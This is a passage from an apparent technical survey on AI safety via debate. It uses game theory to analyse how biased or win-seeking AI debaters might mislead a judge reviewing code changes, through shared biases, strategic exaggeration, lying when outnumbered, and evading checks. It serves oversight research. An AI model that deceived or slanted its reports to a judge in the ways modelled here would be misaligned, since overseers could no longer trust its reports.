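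Debaters are biased in opposite directions mainly because they argue opposite sides, but anything they have in common can also bias them in the same direction. Copies of one base model may have the same blind spots, training may have taught both debaters to overstate risks, or both may slant their arguments toward what the judge prefers. Some of these shared biases would exist even without assigned roles, but they still mislead the judge.

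Competition limits the damage from the opposed part of the debaters' biases. Suppose the true probability of failure is 0.30, the opposed part is 0.10 and the shared part is 0.04. Then Alice wants the judge to answer 0.24 and Bob wants 0.44. If Bob pushes the estimate up to 0.35, Alice gains by lowering it.

Now suppose the opposed part is 0.04 and the shared part is 0.10. Bob still wants 0.44, but Alice wants 0.36. Both prefer any estimate between 0.30 and 0.42 to the truth, so Alice has no reason to object if Bob pushes the estimate up to 0.36. In general, the debaters want to move the estimate in opposite directions only if the opposed part is larger than the shared part. Even when they want to move it in the same direction, the lower-report rule can reveal the truth if both report at the same time.

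A shared mistake is harder to deal with than a shared preference. If Alice and Bob both misread evidence for 0.30 as evidence for 0.20, they will both sincerely report 0.20, and the judge is likely to take their agreement as confirmation.

The tournament and mock-court experiments compared the two sides' answers, which measures the opposed part of their biases but cancels out the shared part. To measure the shared part, a developer needs questions with known answers. Two copies of one model can be almost equally well informed, as the theory of two speakers assumes, but they are also likely to share biases that comparing their answers would miss.

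### Competition among misaligned models

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general theory of what competition can do. It considers a user who consults several AI models, each with objectives that differ somewhat from the user's. Its game extends Bayesian persuasion, the economic theory of speakers who commit in advance to a rule for what they will reveal.

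1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its model will reply at any point in any conversation.
2. The user sees all the rules and decides how to question the models.
3. The models observe their evidence, and the user talks to each of them privately.
4. The user chooses an action, and everyone's payoff depends on that action and on the truth.

The main assumption is that the user's utility function lies close to the convex hull of the models' utility functions, meaning the set of their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Specifically, some weighted average plus a constant must be within ε of the user's utility for every possible action and truth.

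For example, suppose a doctor consults several medical models, each of which favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. Because a sale for one company is a lost sale for another, the models' preferences for their sponsors can cancel out when averaged. If every relevant company has a model on the market, the models' average preferences match the doctor's exactly, even though no single model is trustworthy.

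Collina and colleagues compare the user's result with what a single, perfectly aligned model would provide. They prove that three main guarantees hold in every equilibrium among the providers.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|
| Questions all the models and responds optimally | One aligned model could teach the user the best action | That of an aligned model, minus 2ε |
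| States honest estimates and usually, but not always, picks the better action | What the user knows and what the models know are substitutes | The best possible, minus 2ε and further errors |
| Tests all the models, then uses only the best one | None | That of an aligned model, minus 2ε |

To see why the first guarantee holds, suppose that one provider switches to the conversation rule of an aligned model. The user then learns the best action, and the outcome is the same whichever provider switches. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each already does at least as well as it would after the switch. The same is true of any weighted average of their utilities. One such average is nearly the user's own utility, so the user also does about as well as after the switch. Each of the two approximations adds at most ε to the user's shortfall.

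The second guarantee doesn't require that the user can learn exactly which action is best, but it does require the two sides' information to be substitutes, meaning roughly that what the user knows is less useful once the models' evidence is available. The further errors shrink as the conversation lengthens, but the proven rate is very slow. For a choice between two actions, the formula requires about 120 trillion rounds to guarantee estimates within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. Real conversations may converge much faster than this worst case.

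The third guarantee comes from changing the game. If the user were doing much worse than with an aligned model, any provider could attract the user by offering the aligned rule. The final action still affects the payoffs of the models the user doesn't choose, unlike in a contest where each model's payoff depends only on whether it is picked.

### Why the models must react to each other

Hearing several biased speakers is not enough by itself. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a court case in which the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same points as the judge for a conviction and nothing for an acquittal, while the defence lawyer gets the same points as the judge for an acquittal and nothing for a conviction. The lawyers' points always add up to the judge's, so the convex-hull condition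 holds exactly.

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The judge would convict without further information, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. When the judge hears "innocent", the chance of guilt is exactly 1/2, and the judge acquits because ties go to the defendant. Half of the guilty defendants go free, and the judge averages 5/3 points instead of 2.

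If the prosecutor takes the defence's strategy into account, revealing who is guilty earns the prosecutor 4/3 of a point on average, while staying silent earns only 2/3. The defence lawyer likewise gains by identifying innocent defendants if the prosecutor tries to have everyone convicted. In equilibrium the judge always reaches the right verdict.

Both lawyers in this example care somewhat about the truth, since a correct win is worth more to them than a wrong one. Debaters who care only about the verdict do not meet the condition, because they get the same payoff from an approval whether the change is safe or unsafe. No average of their payoffs can reward approving a safe change and penalise approving an unsafe one. If a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge and a wrong one 0, ε is at least 1/2 for these debaters and the guarantee is vacuous.

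Another result can still cover such debaters. Ravindran and Cui, whose work Collina and colleagues discuss, proved that competition between committed speakers with exactly opposed preferences leads to full revelation under a technical condition that can hold only if the judge has a different best action for every possible truth. A simple guilty-or-innocent case can satisfy this condition, but a yes-or-no verdict on a graded question can't, because there are more possible truths than verdicts.

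### The condition for squared errors

For a graded question, the convex-hull condition takes a simple form. A debater with bias b_i has the payoff −(a − θ − b_i)², which expands to

−(a − θ)² + 2b_i(a − θ) − b_i².

The first term is the judge's own payoff and the last is a constant. A weighted average of the debaters' payoffs therefore matches the judge's payoff, up to a constant, exactly when the same weighted average of their biases is zero. Since the weights can't be negative, this requires biases on both sides of zero, or at least one bias equal to zero.

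Biases of +0.2 and −0.1 meet the condition because their average is zero with a weight of 1/3 on the first debater and 2/3 on the second. Biases of +0.05 and +0.15 do not, because no weighted average of them is closer to zero than 0.05. The first pair has a shared part of 0.05 and an opposed part of 0.15, and the second has a shared part of 0.10 and an opposed part of 0.05. The condition holds exactly when the opposed part is at least as large as the shared part. Otherwise, the closest weighted average differs from zero by the shared part minus the opposed part.

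A gap of 0.05 is enough to make the general guarantee useless. The unmatched term, 0.1(a − θ), can be as large as 0.1 in either direction, so ε is 0.1 and the judge could lose up to 0.2. That is more than the 0.083 lost by a judge who learns nothing.

However, this guarantee is too pessimistic for squared-error payoffs. Goltsman and colleagues noted that a speaker with such a payoff chooses to tell the truth if it can commit to a way of reporting. This holds even if its bias is large and it has no opponent, so the convex-hull condition is sufficient here but not necessary.

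Commitment helps a judge much less when a speaker wants the same answer whatever the truth is. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) considers a user who guesses a series of yes-or-no facts and a single AI model whose objective is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. Suppose the user must guess whether each of several components has a fault, and each has one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The model reports every real fault and also reports a fault in 3/7 of the sound components. A reported fault is then real exactly half the time, so the user might as well accept the report. The user guesses correctly for 70 per cent of the components on average, the same as by guessing that all of them are sound.

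Yachbes and Tardos prove that a user facing such a model gains nothing when the facts are independent. When the facts are related, the model's best strategy can leave the user at most 50 per cent better off than guessing. A second model with different aims matters much more in such cases than for squared errors.

With two debaters, the convex hull is only the line segment between their utility functions, so few possible user utility functions lie in it. If the question has two parts, such as the risk of failure and the cost of repair, the user's utility function lies on that segment only if the debaters' biases point in exactly opposite directions or one of them has no bias. This is almost the reverse of Battaglini's construction, which works unless the biases lie on one line. The results differ because Battaglini's speakers make no commitments, and the judge uses each speaker to check the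 other.

### Commitment and cheap talk

Collina and colleagues justify the commitment by noting that providers train a model at great expense and then deploy it with fixed weights, so it replies to everyone according to the same rule. They add that cheap-talk models may become more relevant as AI agents start to remember and adapt.

Without commitment, the proof fails at the step where one provider switches to an honest rule. In cheap talk, the judge doesn't see the switch, so a judge who ignores Bob keeps ignoring him after he switches. Babbling is therefore still an equilibrium when the biases are +0.2 and −0.1, even though the convex-hull condition holds exactly.

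The theory requires the user to know how each model behaves, in addition to requiring fixed weights. A company that has checked thousands of a model's answers may come close to knowing this, but a judge who reads one debate about an unfamiliar code change does not, even if the debaters' weights never change.

The listener can also commit to a rule. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two sellers who each know the quality of their own product and want the buyer to choose it. If the buyer picks the product that looks better, honesty may not be an equilibrium. But the buyer can publish a choice rule in advance, possibly a randomized one, that makes full honesty an equilibrium and gives the buyer the highest possible payoff. The sellers also commit to how they will report, so this result doesn't carry over directly to cheap talk.

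### Testing the convex-hull condition

To check whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 mini to score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated those scores as the user's utility. They then made 100 "misaligned" models by rewording the prompt. The best weighted average of these models' scores had a squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single model. In a second test, with real people's average film ratings as the target, the error was about 71 per cent lower. Results were similar when the prompts described distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher or a fan of action films.

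They also compared individual people's answers to surveys of American public opinion with those of nine language models. Again, combinations of models matched people better than any single model did. These tests support the general idea that a group of models can span a user's preferences better than one model. But the researchers measured average errors, whereas the theorems depend on the largest error, and they needed the user's own answers to find the right weights.

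Collina and colleagues show that if each model's utility equals the user's plus independent random errors, a simple average of enough models will satisfy the condition. With two actions and two possible truths, about 250 models are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. In the experiment, however, the simple average did poorly, and on the film ratings it was worse than the best single model. This suggests that the models shared errors, which averaging can't remove.

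Finally, the researchers used payoff tables with five or six providers to calculate equilibria of the game in which the user picks one model. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees and usually better, and going from one provider to two often brought a large gain. Because the players were payoff tables and not language models, this confirms the mathematics but not that real models would compete this way. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a related paper, extends the theory to many users with different aims.

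### Averaging reports when the biases are unknown

So far the judge has known the debaters' biases. Now suppose each debater reports the truth plus a random bias that the judge doesn't know. Across many questions, each debater's bias has mean zero and variance s², and the two debaters' biases have correlation r. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models that reported roughly the truth plus a bias, though in their case the bias was known.

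If the judge averages the two reports, the expected squared error is

(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2.

Averaging the two reports cancels the opposed part of the bias but leaves all of the shared part. The table uses s = 0.1, which gives a single report an error of 0.01. The typical gap is the standard deviation of the difference between the two reports.

| Correlation r | Typical gap between the reports | Squared error of the average |
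|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.009 |

With a correlation r of 0.8, the second debater reduces the error by only 10 per cent. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the error can't fall below rs², or 0.008. The gaps between reports are also misleading, because reports with highly correlated biases are usually close together. The judge therefore sees the most agreement where the average is least accurate.

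This example assumes that the debaters do not respond to the judge's rule, so it is not an equilibrium. If the judge always averages the reports, a debater that wants to move the estimate by 0.1 has to move its own report by more than that. When the biases are independent, each debater does best to exaggerate by twice its bias, which raises the error from 0.005 to 0.02. At a correlation of 0.8, each expects the other to push in the same direction and exaggerates by only 1.1 times its bias, for an error of 0.011. As the correlation approaches −1, the exaggeration grows until the reports hit the ends of the scale. Opposed biases therefore cancel well if the debaters report naively, but a judge who always averages gives strategic debaters with opposed biases a reason to exaggerate more.

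A rational judge would notice the exaggeration and respond to it, so unknown biases need an analysis of both sides' strategies.

### Why good news is hard to believe

Investors may not know whether a financial analyst wants to inform them or to push up a stock's price. In *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, Morgan and Stocken (2003) prove that any uncertainty about an analyst's incentives makes it impossible for the analyst to fully reveal what they know, and that coarse ratings such as "buy" and "hold" arise naturally.

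The code change example shows why. Suppose Bob is probably unbiased, but there is a small chance that he wants the estimate to be 0.04 too high. If the judge accepted every figure, a biased Bob would say 0.34 when the truth is 0.30. To allow for this, the judge has to answer slightly below 0.34 when Bob reports 0.34. But then an unbiased Bob who truthfully reports 0.34 also has a reason to adjust what he says, because the judge won't fully believe him.

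Listeners are mainly suspicious of reports that a biased speaker would want to make. Morgan and Stocken find that well-meaning analysts can sometimes make bad news credible, but never good news. Similarly, if a debater may be too keen to approve code, its warnings are easier to believe than its reassurances. The judge discounts those reassurances even when the debater is unbiased.

### How disclosing a bias can reduce information

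Telling the judge each speaker's bias may leave the judge worse off. In *When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarasz, 2008), the speaker and the listener are often both better off if the speaker's bias stays hidden. Hiding it lets a more biased speaker communicate more precisely, and it can also help less biased speakers if speakers may be biased in different directions.

Suppose Bob wants the judge's estimate to be either 0.04 too high or 0.04 too low, and the judge considers the two equally likely. The true value θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Bob names the estimate he wants. If he says 0.34, θ is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.38, so the judge's best estimate is 0.34. Bob gets the estimate he wants, so he has no reason to exaggerate. Near the ends of the scale, he names the figure between 0.04 and 0.96 that is closest to the estimate he wants, and the judge's best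 estimate is still the figure he names.

The judge's loss in this equilibrium is about 0.0015. If the judge learns that Bob's bias is upward, the best equilibrium has four intervals and a loss of 0.0132, almost nine times as large. With a bias of 0.3, Bob can tell the judge nothing if the bias is known, and the loss is 0.083. Hiding the direction of the bias reduces the loss to 0.054.

This example works only if the judge thinks upward and downward biases are equally likely. If the judge thought an upward bias had a probability of 60 per cent, the best answer to a report of 0.34 would be about 0.33, and Bob would start to exaggerate. Assigned sides remove this balance, since everyone knows that Alice is defending the change. The judge may still not know the size of her bias, or whether she has a leaning unrelated to her side.

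Disclosing a speaker's bias can also hurt the judge when speakers have evidence that the judge can check. In *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022), the expert may have no evidence to show. If the judge knows that the expert wants a high estimate, silence suggests that the expert is hiding bad evidence, and the judge lowers the estimate. This is a mistake when the expert is silent because they have no evidence. The paper finds that disclosure hurts the judge when the bias is small.

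### Asking debaters about their own bias

Speakers might reveal their bias themselves. In *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), experts with either a small or a large bias describe it to a listener before they learn anything about the question. The listener then hires one expert, who learns the truth and gives advice.

In equilibrium, a lone expert does not honestly disclose a bias if the disclosure would affect the advice. A strongly biased expert wants to pass as mildly biased, because the listener then discounts the advice less. Offering a more detailed conversation to experts who admit a strong bias does not solve this, because any offer good enough to make strongly biased experts honest would also tempt mildly biased experts to claim a strong bias.

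When two experts compete for the job, the listener can also vary each one's chance of being hired. This makes honesty possible under some conditions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example where it leaves the listener better off. It works because not being hired is bad for an expert. Copies of a model would need a similar stake in being selected, which the basic debate game does not give them.

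Other studies of speakers with hidden biases reach different conclusions about whether a second speaker helps. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Quement found that more speakers can leave the listener worse off when the speakers speak in turn, while Li found that competition helps.

### Speakers who avoid looking biased

A speaker with no bias may still distort its reports to avoid seeming biased. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an adviser gives advice twice. A good adviser wants what the listener wants, and a bad one always wants a higher estimate. The listener doesn't know which kind the adviser is but learns after each decision whether the advice was right.

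Suppose the adviser in a code review says either "risky" or "safe" and reads the evidence correctly three times in four. The judge at first thinks a good and a bad adviser are equally likely. If the good adviser reports honestly and the bad one always says "risky", the judge's belief that the adviser is good changes as follows.

| Advice | The change turns out to be risky | The change turns out to be safe |
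|---|---|---|
| "Risky" | 43% | 20% |
| "Safe" | 100% | 100% |

A correct warning lowers the adviser's reputation from 50 to 43 per cent, while a false reassurance raises it to 100. Morris proves that in every informative equilibrium, the adviser looks better after saying what a bad adviser would avoid, whatever the truth turns out to be.

A good adviser who sees a real risk must therefore choose between helping now and being believed later. If later decisions matter enough, there is no informative equilibrium for the first decision. The good adviser says "safe" so often that the word no longer tells the listener anything, and the bad adviser then gains nothing by saying something different. This happens even though the good adviser cares only about the quality of the listener's decisions.

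Concern for reputation can also make a bad adviser lie less, and it helps the listener find out who is biased. Morris shows that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the costs. The result also depends on the adviser's information being unreliable and impossible to check. If the adviser always knew the truth, the listener could treat any wrong report as proof of bias, and concern for reputation could then support honesty. An adviser who dislikes lying in itself is also more likely to remain honest.

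A debater rewarded only for the verdict in one debate has no reputation to protect. But a developer may compare a model's record across many debates, or training may have taught the model to avoid sounding alarmist or partisan. Two copies of the model would then avoid the same claims, so neither would raise them even though they are competing. Assigning sides at random helps somewhat, because a model told to argue that a change is risky reveals little about its own leanings by doing so. It helps less with points that the model's side doesn't require it to make.

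### Should the judge know the debaters' leanings?

The effect of telling the judge about a bias depends on whether the debaters adjust to what the judge knows. If Bob reports the truth plus his bias, a judge who knows the bias can correct for it. If Bob instead anticipates the correction, telling the judge can do more harm than good, as in the example with a hidden direction.

The case for telling the judge about a bias is strongest when both debaters share it, because neither has a reason to mention it and averaging their reports doesn't remove it. If tests on questions with known answers show that both debaters overstate risks by 0.10 on average, the judge can subtract that average but can't correct for how the bias varies between questions. A developer could wait until training has ended to give the judge this information, so that the debaters don't learn to work around it.

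Human judges may also react badly to a warning. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest could trust the advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it, if they felt obliged to serve the adviser's interests. People may not feel this obligation towards an AI debater. A specific correction, such as "these debaters overstate risks by about 0.10", also gives the judge more information than a general warning that the debaters may be biased.

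## Debaters who mainly want to win

When Alice and Bob care about the judge's estimate, some estimates are bad for both of them, and the judge can use these to deter lying. The judge can't do this with a yes-or-no verdict, because one debater always benefits. Alice wins if the judge approves the code change, and Bob wins if the judge rejects it.

### Why the verdict cannot depend on the truth

Suppose both debaters know whether the change is safe and care only about winning, and the judge can't check anything they say. The debate may have any number of rounds. The judge approves the change with a probability that depends only on the transcript, and may commit to this rule in advance.

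The judge can't see whether a change is safe, so the judge applies the same rule to safe and unsafe changes. The debaters can also make the same statements for the same reward in both cases, so they play the same zero-sum game. The mathematical survey *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) notes that each player in such a game gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium. Alice's payoff is her chance of winning, so she wins the same share of debates about safe and unsafe changes (60 per cent of each, for example), and the information loss is 1.

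Swapping strategies between the two cases gives a direct proof. Let W(a, b) be Alice's chance of winning when she plays a and Bob plays b. Suppose they play a₁ and b₁ when the change is safe, and a₂ and b₂ when it is unsafe.

1. When the change is safe, Alice could play a₂ instead. In equilibrium she can't gain from this, so W(a₁, b₁) ≥ W(a₂, b₁).
2. When the change is unsafe, Bob could play b₁ instead. He can't gain either, so W(a₂, b₁) ≥ W(a₂, b₂).

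Together, these mean that Alice wins at least as often when the change is safe as when it is unsafe. Swapping the two cases shows that she also wins at least as often when it is unsafe, so her chance of winning is the same in both. The hidden coin that Irving and colleagues describe is a special case.

Ravindran and Cui's full-revelation result is consistent with this, because their speakers commit to a reporting rule before they learn the truth, while Alice and Bob choose what to say after they learn it.

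### Adding a small role term

Each debater now gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, plus a role term whose best and worst possible values differ by at most e. For example, Alice's role term might subtract 0.04 times the squared distance between the judge's estimate and the one she wants. If both estimates lie between 0 and 1, e is at most 0.04.

The same swaps show how far the verdict can now depend on the truth. When the change is safe, Alice may prefer a₁ to a₂ even if a₂ wins more often, but only if she gives up no more than e in her chance of winning. Bob may likewise give up at most e when the change is unsafe. The two inequalities become

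W(a₁, b₁) ≥ W(a₂, b₁) − e and W(a₂, b₁) ≥ W(a₂, b₂) − e,

so W(a₁, b₁) ≥ W(a₂, b₂) − 2e. Exchanging the cases again gives the other direction. Alice's chance of winning therefore differs by at most 2e between safe and unsafe changes. This bound is a direct derivation from standard zero-sum reasoning, not a published theorem about role-induced bias.

With e = 0.05, the difference is at most ten percentage points, and the information loss is at least 0.9. If safe and unsafe changes are equally common, the verdict is right at most 55 per cent of the time. If the debaters' role terms have different ranges, the limit on the difference is the sum of the two ranges.

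A judge can reach this limit. Suppose each debater can make a strong claim or a weak one, and making a false strong claim lowers a debater's payoff by 0.05 because training has made it reluctant to lie. The judge commits to approve with probability 50 per cent, or 55 per cent if only Alice makes the strong claim and 45 per cent if only Bob does. The debater who is right makes the strong claim. The other debater would gain 0.05 from making it too but lose 0.05 from lying, so it may as well make the weak one. The judge then approves 55 per cent of safe changes and 45 per cent of unsafe ones.

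However, this works only if the judge keeps to the rule. When only Alice makes the strong claim, the judge can infer that the change is safe and would rather approve it for certain. If Bob expects that, he will lie and accept the 0.05 penalty, because being honest would lose him the debate.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) finds something similar in a model where every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate. Free messages carry no information, no matter how many rounds the exchange has, but messages can be partly informative if their costs differ between types, even by an arbitrarily small amount.

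### When debaters choose their own answers

The 2e bound assumes that the debaters have fixed, opposite sides. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studies speakers who choose their own answers. Each speaker wants the judge to pick its answer, and also gains or loses a small amount if the answer the judge picks is right. If there is only one speaker and the judge has to accept its answer, the speaker is sure to be picked, so only the small amount affects which answer it gives. The speaker tells the truth if the amount is positive and lies if it is negative.

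With more debaters, the result depends on how many there are. Sornwanee's debaters choose between two answers in turn and then present arguments. The judge takes each argument at face value, and arguments for the true answer are slightly more convincing. If there are two debaters, both will tell the truth even if they slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, because if the first lied, the second could win outright by giving the true answer.

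Three debaters who mainly want to win, but slightly prefer to mislead the judge, will all lie. Two debaters outweigh one, so if the first two disagree, the third can win with either side and joins the one that misleads the judge. The first two anticipate this, so they lie too. Sornwanee proves that the pattern continues: debaters tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd. The pattern reverses if the debaters slightly want the judge to be right but the true answer is slightly harder to argue for. Adding a third debater can therefore let a tiny role-induced preference determine the verdict.

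### When the judge can check some claims

If the judge can check some claims, a debater defending a falsehood may have fewer arguments that survive checking, so the game differs depending on whether the change is safe. Heckett and Conitzer define a separate zero-sum game for each possible truth, given a fixed judging rule. Each game has a value v. Alice can guarantee herself at least that chance of winning, and Bob can keep her chance from exceeding it.

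In Heckett and Conitzer's main example, two economists each give a politician four genuine historical examples that support their own side. One economist has 32 examples to choose from and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more. The first can submit 35,960 different sets of four, and the second only 70. If the politician announces a suitable, partly random list of preferred sets in advance, the economist with more choices can almost always find a winning set. Heckett and Conitzer show that some rule of this kind picks the wrong economist at most 0.0035 per cent of the time, assuming that each economist knows what the other can submit.

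Role terms can move Alice's chance of winning by at most e from the value of the game, v. She can always switch to the strategy that guarantees her v, and switching lowers her payoff from role terms by at most e. She would therefore switch if she won less often than v − e, and Bob would do the same if Alice won more often than v + e. With e = 0.05, the politician's error could rise from 0.0035 per cent to at most about 5 per cent.

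The proof also shows that if only Alice has a role term, her chance of winning lies between v − e and v. She may give up some chance of winning to satisfy her bias, but the bias can't help her win against an opponent who plays well.

Suppose the judge's rule gives Alice a value of 0.9 when the change is safe and 0.2 when it is unsafe. Without role terms, the information loss is 0.3. With role terms and e = 0.05, the loss is between 0.2 and 0.4. If the judge can't check anything, the two values are equal, which gives the 2e bound again.

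A small role term e can still matter if the judging rule separates true and false claims only slightly. In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, a debater with a true claim and a stable argument for it can always win. A false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of times the debaters break a claim into smaller ones and ρ measures how sensitive each step is to errors. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that minimum is 1/64, so one debate may separate true from false claims by only about 1.6 percentage points. A role term of 0.05 can outweigh that difference.

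Repeating the debate solves this if Alice must win every debate to earn the reward. A false claim has at most a 4.3 per cent chance of surviving 200 debates, while a true one can always survive. If the role terms are still worth at most 0.05 over the whole series, Alice wins the series at least 95 per cent of the time with a true claim and at most 9.3 per cent of the time with a false one.

These limits apply to a fixed judging rule. A judge who learns about the role terms may choose a different rule, which will change the games' values.

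### What the bounds leave out

A mistaken belief isn't part of a debater's payoff, so e doesn't limit its effect. Suppose Alice thinks an argument will win 90 per cent of the time, but it really wins 20 per cent of the time because the judge can check it and will usually reject it. If she uses it instead of an argument that wins 60 per cent of the time, her chance of winning falls by 40 percentage points, even though she cares only about winning. Prasad and Nguyen's overconfident debaters could make this kind of mistake.

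Debaters can also be more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found. If models usually believe the truth, they might argue less well for false claims without choosing to, and the verdict could be more accurate than the bounds allow. The paper's experiments could not test this because they did not measure the judge's accuracy.

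The bounds also assume that each debater finds its best strategy. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally, and that the behavior of nearly optimal debaters is what matters. If each debater falls short of its best payoff by up to g, the limits become e + g and 2(e + g). With e = 0.05 and g = 0.2, the chance of approval could differ by up to 50 percentage points between safe and unsafe changes, even if the judge can check nothing. The difference could go in either direction, because the debater defending the truth may play worse than its opponent.

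One remedy is to calculate the value using only strategies that the debaters can carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define their debate game over limited sets of strategies for this reason. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires the honest debater to have a strategy that runs in limited time and wins often enough. The value then accounts for the debaters' computational limits, but they still have to find the best available strategies.

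If e is 1/2 or more, the 2e bound permits any verdict, and role terms this large can help or harm the judge. Suppose Alice loses 2 whenever the judge approves an unsafe change. She would then rather lose the debate than win it with a false claim, so she concedes when the change is unsafe, and the judge can trust her when she doesn't concede. But a role term that depends only on who wins, such as a vendor's commission on a sale, only makes winning more valuable. If the debaters care only about winning, the verdict still can't depend on the truth.

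Wanting to win can be useful when speakers also care about the decision. In *Motives and Implementation*, Glazer and Rubinstein (1998) consider experts who each have some unreliable information. If the experts care only about reaching the right decision, every procedure has an equilibrium that doesn't make the best use of their information. If each also wants the judge to accept their own recommendation, there is a procedure whose only equilibrium outcome is the best decision.

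Finally, the bounds limit how often each side wins, but they don't limit what the judge can learn from the transcript. If a judge picks the winner by tossing a coin, the verdict gives no information about the change, but the debaters also can't improve their chance of winning by lying. Debaters who are even slightly reluctant to lie will then tell the truth, and the judge can read it in the transcript.

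If the debaters instead slightly prefer particular estimates, they will slant their statements as in the cheap-talk models. The bias size b then matters rather than the weight of the role term, because that term no longer competes with winning.

### When the debaters know different things

A judge who cannot check anything may still reach the right verdict if neither debater knows the full answer. Suppose Alice knows which of two versions of a library the code change was written for, and Bob knows which version the production system runs. The change is safe if the versions match, and all four combinations are equally likely. The judge approves the change if the versions Alice and Bob report match.

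Alice wins half the time whatever she says, because she doesn't know what Bob will report, and Bob is in the same position. Both can therefore tell the truth, and if they do, the verdict is always right. But lying would win just as often, so if Alice slightly prefers to name the newer version, she will always name it, and the verdict will no longer depend on the truth.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a more robust case. An expert knows a number, which is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and a quack knows nothing about it. Both state a number at the same time, and each wants only to be chosen. The judge wants to choose the expert but, unlike the speakers, doesn't know which one that is.

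The judge also has a rough private estimate of the number, which is off by at most h. If a speaker's number is further than h from this estimate, it must be wrong. Without the estimate, the judge could do no better than guess, because the speakers would play the same zero-sum game whichever of them was the expert.

In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random from the whole scale. If only one number fits the judge's estimate, the judge chooses the speaker who gave it and is certain to be right. If both fit, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert. Overall, the judge chooses the expert with probability 1 − h/2 + h²/6.

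| Largest error in the judge's estimate, h | Judge is certain who the expert is | Judge chooses the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 79% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |

The equilibrium depends on what the judge does when both numbers fit. If the judge tossed a coin, the quack would choose a number near the middle of the scale, because these are more likely to fit the judge's estimate. The judge can prevent this by favouring the more extreme number. Under one rule that Hörner and Onuchic construct for h = 0.5, a speaker who says 1 wins 83 per cent of the time when both numbers fit and the other speaker's number is less extreme. The judge loses nothing by doing this, because the two speakers are equally likely to be right in those cases.

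### Why more debate does not help this judge

A longer or more elaborate debate can't improve on this equilibrium. Under any procedure, the quack can claim to be the expert and behave as an honest expert would after seeing some other number. The judge makes a mistake exactly when they choose the quack, so once the expert is truthful, the judge and the quack play a zero-sum game. Hörner and Onuchic prove that imitation guarantees the quack at least its value in this game, h/2 − h²/6, even if the judge commits to a procedure in advance.

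Letting the speakers take turns can leave the judge worse off. When h is below 1/4 and the second speaker hears the first, every equilibrium with a truthful expert is worse for the judge than the equilibrium where they speak at the same time.

Hörner and Onuchic note an exception for a judge who can commit to choosing nobody. Both speakers know who the expert is, so the judge could, for example, ask each to name the expert and choose nobody if they disagree. The quack loses either way and so has no reason to lie, but a small role term could give him one. The judge can give him a reason to be honest by choosing the speaker they did not name 6 per cent of the time when the two agree. With e = 0.05, the quack then prefers to name the real expert if he expects the expert to do the same. However, agreeing on the wrong speaker is also an equilibrium.

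### How a small bias affects the expert and the quack

Hörner and Onuchic prove that under the tie-breaking rules they construct, the expert does strictly better by reporting the truth than by reporting anything else. A false number is more likely to conflict with the judge's estimate, and any advantage from sounding more extreme doesn't make up for this.

Their model also implies how much lying lowers the expert's chance of being chosen. Suppose h = 0.5 and the judge tosses a coin if neither number fits. Misstating the number by 0.1 then lowers the expert's chance by at least 2.5 percentage points, and this minimum loss grows in proportion to the lie. The expert still tells the truth if its role term gains less than this from exaggerating. With e = 0.05, it never misstates the number by more than 0.2. If the judge keeps to the same rule, the chance of choosing the expert falls from 79 per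 cent to no lower than 74 per cent.

The quack, by contrast, is indifferent between all numbers, so even a tiny role term can determine which one he states. For example, a quack who slightly wants to please the judge will always say 0, the judge's best guess beforehand. But the quack wins equally often with any number, so this doesn't make the judge less accurate as long as the expert is truthful. A judge who notices the habit can use it to identify the quack.

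The result fits a debate in which one model has access to the relevant files and the other has to guess. It also holds when the quack has some knowledge, as long as that knowledge is a less precise version of the expert's. But Hörner and Onuchic's argument no longer applies if the speakers' errors are independent, which may well be the case for two copies of a model that read the same code and make different mistakes.

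## Evidence the judge can check and the cost of lying

If debaters care only about winning and the judge can check nothing, the verdict carries no information. Evidence the judge can check changes this, because a debater can produce the log of a failed test only if the test failed. A cost of lying also changes it, because making the same statement then leaves a debater worse off if it is false than if it is true.

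### Why debaters show what they know

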